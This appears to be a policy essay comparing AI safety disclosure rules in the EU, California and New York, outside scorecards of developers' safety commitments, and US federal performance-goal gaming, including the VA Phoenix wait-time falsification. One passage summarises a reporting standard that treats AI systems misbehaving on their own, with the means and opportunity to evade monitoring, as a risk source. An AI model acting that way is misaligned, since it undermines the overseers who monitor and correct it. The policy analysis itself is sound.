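The Code's Transparency chapter includes a template, the Model Documentation Form, with fields for the model's release date, size, input and output types, training compute, energy use and other details. The form marks which fields are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A signatory may record the same information in another way and doesn't have to publish the completed form. The EU has therefore standardized the description of a model, which usually needs only a number or a short phrase in each field, but has left the safety argument as prose.

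In serious cases, the Code sets shorter deadlines for incident reports than California does. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

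If thieves copied the weights of a model belonging to Norland AI, the fictional developer from earlier, and nobody got hurt, Norland would have five days under the Code to tell the AI Office. In California and New York, the theft alone wouldn't be a reportable incident, because their definitions require death or bodily injury. A database combining the three sets of reports would therefore show the theft only in the EU data.

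### When a false statement breaks the law

California's SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. New York copies these rules almost word for word. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The ban on misleading statements about risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses name only large ones.

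A large developer can also pay a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, which is why Kodama and Chen describe the commitments in it as legally binding. Anthropic probably breaks no law if it misses a date on its roadmap, because it expressly presents those goals as non-binding. But if it claimed to have met a goal when it knew it hadn't, that could well be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

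Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. That clause does not cover misleading claims on a company's website, though they may breach other rules.

These bans make structured disclosure more valuable, but they also give companies a reason to avoid it, because a number is easier to prove false than a vague phrase. If Norland writes that it tested its safeguards "thoroughly", a court would struggle to call this a lie. If it enters 34 days in a field for the length of the test and the laboratory's invoices show 12, the case is much simpler. Norland's lawyers would therefore probably advise it to stay with prose unless that field were mandatory.

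*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules.

California has since begun to fill this gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) describes two recently signed bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The announcement also recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and that independent testing become mandatory. These proposals also matter for the format of disclosures, because an auditor who checks several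 companies against one standard needs definitions that apply to all of them.

### One assessment under three sets of rules

Developers often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU all cover the risks of such use, but in different ways.

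| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | "Systemic risk", with no figure |
| Cyberattacks | Only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Same | Cyber offence in general |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | With the Model Report, when the model reaches the market |
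| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |

A single field called "internal-use risk" would hide most of these differences. If Norland's newest model helped a human employee break into a power company's network, this would fall under cyber offence in the EU. In California and New York, the human's involvement may take it outside the definition of a cyberattack, however much damage the attack could do. A rating of "low" might then be correct in a Californian report but wrong in a European one. The record would need to identify the legal definition behind each rating or use narrower fields that every regime could share, such as whether the model can find unknown software flaws by itself.

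The timing is also hard to reconcile. California and New York require a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk. If Norland makes no assessment in a given quarter, it may have nothing to send. A blank field in a shared database could mean that Norland found no risk, that it didn't assess it, or that it chose a different schedule. Separate fields for the reporting period and the date of the latest assessment would distinguish these cases.

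In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, draft a standard for a single report that would satisfy all three regimes. The standard distinguishes between two sources of danger, AI systems that misbehave on their own and human insiders who misuse them. For each, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity. An AI system's means include its hacking ability, for example, and its opportunity depends on what it can reach inside the company and who is monitoring it.

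This gives six headings that don't depend on any one statute's definition of catastrophe. A developer could fill them in once and add whatever each regulator needs. Maheshwari and colleagues also say a developer should write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it why this is safe. With quarterly summaries alone, a model could be used inside the company for six weeks and go on sale before the next summary was due.

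The standard is a guide to writing reports and doesn't specify a file format. Much of the content it covers is argument, which won't fit in a data field. The indicators under the six headings would fit better, but the ones on insider threats are mainly for regulators. A public version of the record would have to omit those and, ideally, mark the omission.

### Proposals for a common form

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that regulators are missing an important kind of evidence. The Code names the stages at which developers must disclose information, but developers largely define what is relevant at each stage. The judgment calls they make in doing so can look like technical necessities.

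One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test of dangerous abilities could mean that the model was unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger but avoids missing it.

A choice like this can change a result a great deal. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and about 57 percent if the tester leaves them out. Two developers whose models performed identically could publish different scores under the same heading, and a reader would conclude that one model was far more dangerous.

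Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life where such choices arise. Developers would have to place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it, but would remain free to decide as they liked. The office could then see which companies tend to make the same choices and which are outliers. The taxonomy would resemble the shared dictionaries that companies use to tag their financial accounts, except that its items would be decisions rather than amounts of money.

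This would work well for refusals, where the options are few and easy to name, but less well for another of Martino Lena's examples, Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A company can always supply a respectable reason for such a decision, and the taxonomy would include no standard for judging it. The office would still have the decision on record and could look for the same decision by other companies.

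ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal regime for developers that have reached 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The part on the automation of AI research is modeled on the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

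The filings would centre on measures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work in each category of research and the share of AI outputs that a human examines. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI had replaced, would only supplement these measures. This seems sensible after the dispute over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of research, where the main figure was the company's own estimate. But compute logs also need interpretation. If an employee approves every tenth step of an AI agent's work, someone has to decide whether the other nine count as autonomous.

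ARI would put the broad categories in the statute and leave subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines to later rulemaking, so regulators could change them as research changed. It would also penalize knowingly false filings while protecting developers that correct honest mistakes. For companies that intend to report truthfully, that would ease the lawyers' worry about precise numbers.

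Outsiders would gain less, because the filings would be confidential. ARI wants public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, though it also wants the government to publish periodic aggregate reports. It proposes a public federal catalogue of safety frameworks, which would at least put them all in one place. ARI doesn't specify a file format for either.

### The case for leaving the form open

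Opponents of detailed requirements usually argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, making them disclose the evidence, and helping the government check it. On this view, the variety among frameworks is useful because regulators can learn which approaches work before they choose one.

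A form can become outdated. If California had designed one in 2025 around Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, it would have fitted the company's policy badly by February 2026, when Anthropic stopped building its commitments around them. A form can also narrow what companies look for. If it has a box for biological weapons but none for a danger that researchers discover next year, a busy safety team may check only for the dangers listed.

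This is a good argument against fixing the content of tests, thresholds or risk categories too early, but a much weaker one against fixing the fields for basic facts about a disclosure. A developer does not need a mature science of AI risk to record when a commitment took effect, which version it replaced, which model it covers or whether an outsider checked it. Developers could still add as much free text as they wanted.

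Even the harder fields could be revised over time. California must already review each year whether its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. It could review a list of risk categories the same way, although each revision would make it harder to compare new reports with old ones.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries. If it accepts free-form documents for the first few years, companies will build their internal procedures around them, and changing the format later will cost everyone more than setting one now. Ziosi et al. list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since moved to the office.

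## How outside groups turn safety promises into scores

No law yet requires developers to publish their safety commitments as data, so outsiders have started compiling the data themselves. They read what the companies publish, turn it into a list of questions and record an answer for each company, usually with a source and a reason, which produces something a lot like a structured record.

### The White House commitments

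In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on red-teaming, security, watermarking and other matters. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments.

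The commitments weren't written to be scored. One commits companies to "protecting children" without defining what counts. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and wrote criteria for awarding each point. A company earns the point for external red-teaming only if it has organised an exercise for that purpose, so a bug bounty isn't enough. Scoring 16 companies this way meant answering 480 yes-or-no questions.

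The team used only material the companies had released by December 31, 2024. They collected blog posts, model cards and policies, then queried the AI search service Perplexity about each of the 480 pairs to find anything they had missed. Two authors independently scored every pair, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). None of the other ten got above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. A small part of their lead comes from the rubric itself, because forum membership can earn a company two of the 30 points, both for sharing information.

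The averages differ even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

If the search turned up no adequate public evidence, the company got a zero. This is harsh, because only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that lets every engineer download them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that most companies could disclose a little more without any downside, since at least one company had met each of the security indicators.

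The team usually gave companies full marks on commitments that didn't apply to them. Anthropic, for example, scored 100 percent on watermarking because it made no audio or image models. The 92 percent average is therefore a poor measure of how much watermarking companies do, though the eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

This rule also produced two different averages for security. The paper's introduction gives 17 percent and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The detailed results give 23 percent, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks there by default because the team didn't consider it a frontier developer. This also raises Palantir's overall score from 37 to 47 percent.

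The two coders agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But about half of the final scores were a yes, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The coders' result was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The team attributes the 117 disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in companies' documents.

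Some of the final decisions could easily have gone the other way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the team notes that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI, even though it had launched a $2 million AI education fund with Microsoft. According to the coders, the fund covered the capabilities of AI but not its nature, limitations and impact.

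Several companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and these sometimes conflict with the scores. Meta says it fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The coders gave no information-sharing credit for that because they counted only information that goes beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading has some basis, since the commitment refers to sharing "among companies and governments" and a public document reaches both. Salesforce cites its bug bounty programme, but the coders rejected the claim because the company doesn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems. This objection seems stronger, though Salesforce could answer it by stating that the programme covers those systems, if it does.

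### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what companies promise rather than what they have done. The study, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, covers the 12 companies that published safety frameworks after signing commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It excludes system cards and research papers.

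The team took its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It applied them to the frameworks of twelve companies. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it published a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The frameworks total just over 100 pages, and the explanations total more than 100,000 words.

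Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, where 25 means the company has "partially addressed" it and 50 means it has "moderately addressed" it. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance. Its overall score of 34 percent was the highest of the 12 companies.

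Seven of the 12 companies scored 18 percent or less. The median was 18 percent, because Microsoft and Amazon, ranked sixth and seventh, both had that score. The "peer ceiling" of 54 percent is the score of a hypothetical company that matches the best of the 12 on each of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues combined these best scores with the usual weights.

They read the ceiling as a sign that much better frameworks are feasible. It shows that some company was willing to put a version of each of these practices in writing, but not that one company could carry them all out. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five they count as leading in capabilities, and a company with weaker models may find it easier to make strict promises. The method also inflates the ceiling, because the highest of 12 scores is more likely to be one where the coder was too generous.

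SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, as disclosed in the study. The framework belongs to G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 got 90 percent for having a risk committee of senior managers, while no other company got more than 25 percent. That score alone adds about one point to the peer ceiling. G42 could have scored this well without favouritism from the coders, because people who know the criteria will naturally help a company write a framework that covers them.

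One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every type of risk. A definition in words is enough, such as a description of a scenario. Meta got 75 percent. It lists the "catastrophic outcomes" it must strive to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind got 10 percent. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and says it sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models.

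Risk tolerance carries about 2.3 percent of the total weight, so Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion is worth about 1.5 points in the overall score. Meta beat Google DeepMind by only about one point overall, 21 to 20, so Google DeepMind would have finished ahead if the coders had given both companies the same score for risk tolerance.

One researcher made the initial scores for governance and another made the rest. Two more then checked that the team had treated all 12 companies alike. They worked until disagreements were "minimal", but their account gives no agreement rate. Readers can check individual scores against the published quotations, which is a good substitute, but they can't tell how often two new coders would have chosen 25 where this team chose 50.

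### A panel of graders

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, including three from China (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one from Europe (Mistral). Its 37 indicators, in six areas, cover much more than promises, from whistleblower policies to performance on safety benchmarks.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026. They also sent every company a survey of 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely write about, such as how they test models before using them internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so replying raises a company's score slightly. Another indicator records whether the company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it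 is safe and controllable, a policy that a careful company could reject.

Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the areas they knew best. They saw the same evidence but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The organisers converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came top with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

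Letting experts choose the weights helps because a fixed formula can reward a company for ten trivial policies and miss one serious failure. But the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts agreed. They sometimes differed, as on governance at the weaker companies, where some graders found little to evaluate while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

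Five of the eight companies also graded in the Winter 2025 edition have changed grade. Meta rose from D to D+, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. OpenAI's drop may mean very little, because its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report itself gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence and a C in the table below it.

xAI's grade fell further, but the fall has several possible causes. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. The new edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey. The panel also had one new member. The published grades don't show how much each of these mattered.

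### Same company, different scores

| Company | White House commitments | Framework scoring | Index, frameworks only | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | D | F |

Anthropic could deserve both its 80 percent and its 34 percent scores, because most of the difference comes from the rubrics. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for what they considered the minimum standard for public accountability. Stelling and colleagues measured frameworks against industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, and describe their criteria as aspirational.

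The security of model weights is a clearer test, because all three groups considered it. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about it. Amazon got one point out of three, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each. In SaferAI's scoring of the frameworks, Amazon came first with 74 percent, ahead of Microsoft (49) and of Anthropic and OpenAI (40 each). Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names particular encryption standards, and SaferAI's criteria reward that kind of precision. Companies rarely disclose how they protect weights, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it, and a company that discloses nothing loses no points there, though it can in another project.

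The results differ even more for whistleblowing at xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The index panel gave it an F for governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. The panel looked for full policies and a good track record, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. A reader who saw only the 75 percent would be misled about what outsiders know about working at xAI.

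Some scores also differ because the groups graded different versions of a policy. A 2026 revision of the SaferAI study scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and gives it 50 percent for its commitment to pause. The index panel graded a later version, after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, so the panel must have thought the rest of it compared well.

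When the same coders score the old and new versions of a framework against the same criteria, any change in score must come from the new text. Stelling and colleagues did this when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversee its decisions, but the new version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and its score for advisory bodies fell.

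The effect of judgement is harder to separate. For its section on frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The panel ranked Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, while SaferAI ranked Meta narrowly ahead. This could be a difference of opinion, but both companies had also updated their frameworks in the meantime, and the panel was free to choose its own weights. Judgement easily decides the order of companies this close, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Cohere, which came last in the framework scoring with 8 percent.

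### What a common format would save

A common format would remove most of the searching. Wang and colleagues went through hundreds of documents and complained that companies often retire pages or bury important ones several layers deep. If each company published its commitments as records with shared tags, a coder could request every statement on risk tolerance and get the exact wording, date and version in seconds. The coder would not have to copy quotations into a spreadsheet or wonder whether a practice described in a 2022 paper was still in use.

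The White House study gives a zero both to companies that did nothing and to companies that said nothing. It gives a one to companies that kept a promise and to some to which the promise didn't apply. A machine-readable status field with the options "done", "not done", "not disclosed" and "not applicable" would separate these cases. Palantir would then have had to claim publicly that the security commitment didn't apply to it, and readers could have disagreed.

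Outsiders' datasets would also be easier to keep up to date if every score cited the identifier and version of the promise behind it, because software could then list the outdated scores. At present, each score is tied to a question the coders wrote rather than to a particular company promise. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, someone would have had to reread the new text to find out which of its 65 scores still held. Simple checks on the scores would have caught that weight security had two averages and OpenAI had two grades.

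Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done on each one. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same, but point out that the page doesn't show whether those actions are enough.

A machine-readable record could give a coder Google DeepMind's phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" instantly, but deciding whether the phrase defines a risk tolerance would take as much work as before. Even if the coder decided that it does, that wouldn't establish that the tolerance is sensible. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

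Shared records would at least make disagreements between coders easier to study. If SaferAI and the index panel had both scored the same version of the same statements, readers would know that any disagreement didn't come from reading different texts. Two groups that also used the same criteria could publish an agreement rate for each criterion. A criterion on which experts rarely agree probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to rank companies.

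## Goal-setting and gaming under the US Government Performance and Results Act

Anthropic's roadmap is less than a year old, so it provides little evidence of how published goals work over time. US federal agencies have published goals for more than 25 years under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA). Researchers and auditors have studied whether anyone uses the agencies' goals and results, and what staff do when their pay or budget depends on a performance measure.

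### The cycle of plans and reports

GPRA was the first law to require most agencies to set goals, measure their performance and report to Congress on both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, kept the three documents that GPRA required and added priority goals with quarterly reviews. It also requires agencies to publish their plans and reports in machine-readable form.

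| Element | Timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Every four years, early in the second year of a presidential term | General goals and objectives for the agency's main functions |
| Performance plan | Every year, with the budget request | Performance goals, indicators and an official responsible for each goal |
| Performance report | Every year, after the fiscal year ends | Results compared with goals, and reasons for any misses |
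| Priority goals | Every two years | A few of the agency's most important performance goals |

Suppose an agency wants to cut the number of homeless veterans from 30,000 to 27,000 in fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. It puts the goal in the plan that accompanies its budget request in February 2026, along with an indicator, such as a count on one night each year. It can revise the goal in February 2027, because each plan also covers the year in progress. If this is a priority goal, the agency's head and deputy head must review progress every quarter, though the act doesn't require them to publish the reviews.

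The agency publishes its result by about February 2028. Under GPRA itself, the main penalty for missing a goal is additional reporting and planning. If the agency counts 28,500 homeless veterans, it must explain why it missed the target and say either how it will reach it or why that is infeasible. OMB, the White House budget office, also determines each year which goals agencies have missed, and these findings lead to further reports and plans.

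Even an accurate count of homeless veterans wouldn't show that the agency's programme worked, because the number might have fallen due to lower rents or a better economy. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes performance measurement, which includes such counts, from programme evaluation, which can estimate how many veterans would have been homeless without the programme. GPRA's annual reports consist mainly of performance measurement.

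### A goal without a target

At least every four years, OMB must set cross-agency priority goals, which need several agencies to work together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, periodically reviews these goals. One of the goals in GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) went through almost the whole cycle without a result that anyone could judge.

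In August 2022, several months after the legal deadline, OMB set a goal of improving the federal services that affect the public most. As a step toward that goal, OMB said that all the main providers of these services would have staff with the required customer-experience skills by the end of fiscal year 2024. It did not specify what changes in skills the providers needed or how it would measure them.

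OMB published quarterly progress updates from April 2023 to April 2024. Work on the goal ended in January 2025, when the administration left office. In July 2025, GAO found that OMB had not defined the goal in a way that allowed an assessment of progress.

OMB's own goal had a time period but no indicator or target, so it did not meet the standard OMB sets for agencies. In a structured record, the empty target field would have made this obvious in 2022. GAO reported the problem almost three years later, when it was too late to fix the goal.

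### Whether managers used the numbers

The case for GPRA depends on managers using performance information to run their programmes. GAO surveyed federal managers about their use of this information and combined their answers into an index. *Managing for Results* (GAO, 2015) reports that managers' reported use generally did not improve between 2007 and 2013. In most agencies, the most senior career managers' answers to the 2013 survey differed significantly from those of other managers.

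Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu used two surveys to examine whether managers who were more involved in GPRA's routines also used performance data more. They asked the same about PART, a scheme under President George W. Bush in which OMB rated individual programmes.

*Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?*, a Brookings summary of the results, distinguishes two ways managers use performance information. Purposeful use means improving how a programme runs or deciding where its money goes. Passive use means following the law's procedures, for example by revising the goals and measures themselves. Involvement in GPRA or PART generally had little direct effect on purposeful use and was more strongly associated with passive use.

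The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2011) highlighted another of their findings, that managers who reported more attention from OMB seemed to make less use of the data to solve problems or manage staff. The center says OMB's focus on compliance may have undercut better uses. But OMB may also have paid most attention to programmes that were already badly managed, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

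The evidence on the 2010 act is more encouraging. The conference paper *A Performance Management Reform That Works?* applied much the same method to the new routines, controlling for differences between agencies so that one with unusually keen staff wouldn't distort the result. The initial analysis suggested that the routines were increasing the use of data in substantive decisions. Moynihan and Alexander Kroll reached a similar conclusion from GAO's survey data, in an article that the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) described.

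These results can be consistent with GAO's flat averages. By 2013, agencies had held quarterly reviews for only about two years, and the reviews covered few goals. For fiscal years 2014 and 2015, 23 agencies had a total of 91 priority goals. Managers involved in the reviews may have used data more while most of their colleagues did not change. Managers who already liked data may also have been more likely to get involved, which would produce the same correlation even if the reviews had no effect.

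Nearly all of the 22 agencies that told GAO they held the reviews in person said the reviews had helped them make progress on their priority goals. This is weaker evidence, since the agencies were assessing their own meetings.

### The quality of the data

Managers have good reason to ignore data they don't trust. GAO found in 2015 that agencies still had trouble producing complete and reliable performance information. It also found that agencies and OMB had not communicated this information clearly to the public.

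The 2010 act requires agencies to disclose the sources and limitations of their data, how they check the data, how accurate the data need to be, and how they compensate for any limitations. The accuracy needed depends on how the data will be used. A drug trial may need very precise data to protect lives, while a decision about how to publicise a programme may not.

GAO distinguishes verification, which checks whether data are complete, accurate, consistent and timely, from validation, which checks whether they are appropriate for what the agency wants to measure. A clinic could record every appointment date correctly and still have a poor measure of access to care, for example if it left out patients who had given up trying to book. A file format can help with verification by rejecting impossible dates, but it does almost nothing to help with validation.

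Agencies were slow to improve their reporting on data quality. In 2015, GAO did not expect improvement until the 2016 and 2017 reporting cycle. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2021) notes that agencies had by then taken steps to report on the quality of their information.

### Three ways to game a target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares targets in England's public health service with production targets in the Soviet Union, and describes three forms of gaming that were common in the Soviet system.

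Managers may hold back if they expect this year's result to determine next year's target. Bevan and Hood call this the ratchet effect and quote an observation that a wise Soviet director would fulfil the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". This is gaming in a broader sense than usual, since the manager keeps the reported figure lower than it could be.

Results may also bunch around a threshold. If a hospital has to treat everyone within six months, it has a reason to speed up its slowest cases, but it can also let a two-month wait grow to five without penalty. A hospital that treats most patients in two weeks and a few in seven months may get a worse rating than one that makes everybody wait nearly six months.

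The third form is neglecting what isn't measured. During the 2005 British election campaign, a voter confronted Tony Blair with an example. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments further ahead, even for patients who wanted them.

The remedy for each of the first two forms of gaming encourages the other. A regulator can discourage bunching by basing each hospital's target on its own past results, but this gives good hospitals more reason to hold back. If the regulator sets one target for all hospitals, they no longer gain from holding back, but good hospitals can let their performance fall to the target.

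Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports meeting a target, there are at least four possible explanations. It may really be doing well, it may have met the target by neglecting other work, it may have met it in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or it may have missed it and manipulated the data. The regulator can't tell which from the reported figure alone.

### False waiting times in Phoenix

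The best-known American case involved the fourth explanation. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days. In 2014 investigators confirmed that staff in Phoenix, Arizona, had been making waits look shorter than they were.

According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), an existing patient's wait was supposed to run from the date the patient wanted to be seen to the date of the appointment. Many schedulers instead looked up the first free slot and entered its date as the "desired date", which reduced the recorded wait to zero. For example, if a veteran asked on March 1 to come in immediately and the first free slot was on April 10, the recorded wait would be zero days instead of 40.

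Investigators asked 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors how they chose the desired date. Only 10 used the patient's preference, and the other 30 used whatever date was available. In fiscal year 2013, 66 percent of existing patients' primary-care appointments in Phoenix were recorded as having no wait. Staff could also change long waits already in the system. Of the 34 people familiar with a report on waits over 14 days, 11 said they had "fixed" appointments on it, or been told to, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.

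A new patient's measured wait began when a scheduler booked an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Staff delayed the start by printing out requests and keeping them in their desks for days or weeks. Investigators asked 55 employees about the practice, and 28 said they had made or received the printouts. Staff destroyed the printouts after entering the names, so investigators could not work out how long these veterans had waited.

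The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had made shorter waits her "Wildly Important Goal", with posters showing each clinic's progress. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on the time until their third-next available appointment, a measure private hospitals often use because the first two free slots may be recent cancellations. Helman reported that the figure for new patients had fallen from 338 days to 22, but internal records supported only a fall from 231 to about 24.

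Some of that improvement may have been real. In late 2012 the hospital started giving earlier appointments to new patients whose bookings were more than 90 days away, and the figure dropped from 231 days to about 129. It then dropped from 111 days to about 18 between February and May 2013, while schedulers were holding back new requests.

The measure could also get worse when service improved. By February 2014, the share of new patients who got an appointment within 14 days had fallen from 50 to 35 percent. A doctor explained in an email that clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the waiting list, so they were booking appointments further ahead. When a doctor at another VA hospital asked a month later how Phoenix had cut new patients' waits from 238 days to 7, the Phoenix doctor wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

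The inspector general found 40 patients who had died while on the electronic waiting list over about a year. In a wider review of 3,409 patients, the inspector general found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. VA withdrew Helman's 1.5 percent pay rise and $8,495 bonus, and the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. By August 2014 the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 VA sites and confirmed that manipulation was common throughout the system.

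### What the Phoenix database missed

VA already had structured data. Every appointment had dates in defined fields, and software could calculate the waits. People falsified the data when they filled in the fields, so better formatting would not have prevented it.

In April 2014 VA's national database showed fewer than 300 veterans on the Phoenix electronic waiting list, while the hospital's own system showed about 1,400. An automatic comparison of the two would have caught this error, which VA fixed within a day of receiving a support request. The investigators also found more than 3,500 other veterans who were waiting for appointments but were not on the electronic list. Comparing the databases could not have found these veterans, because they were missing from both.

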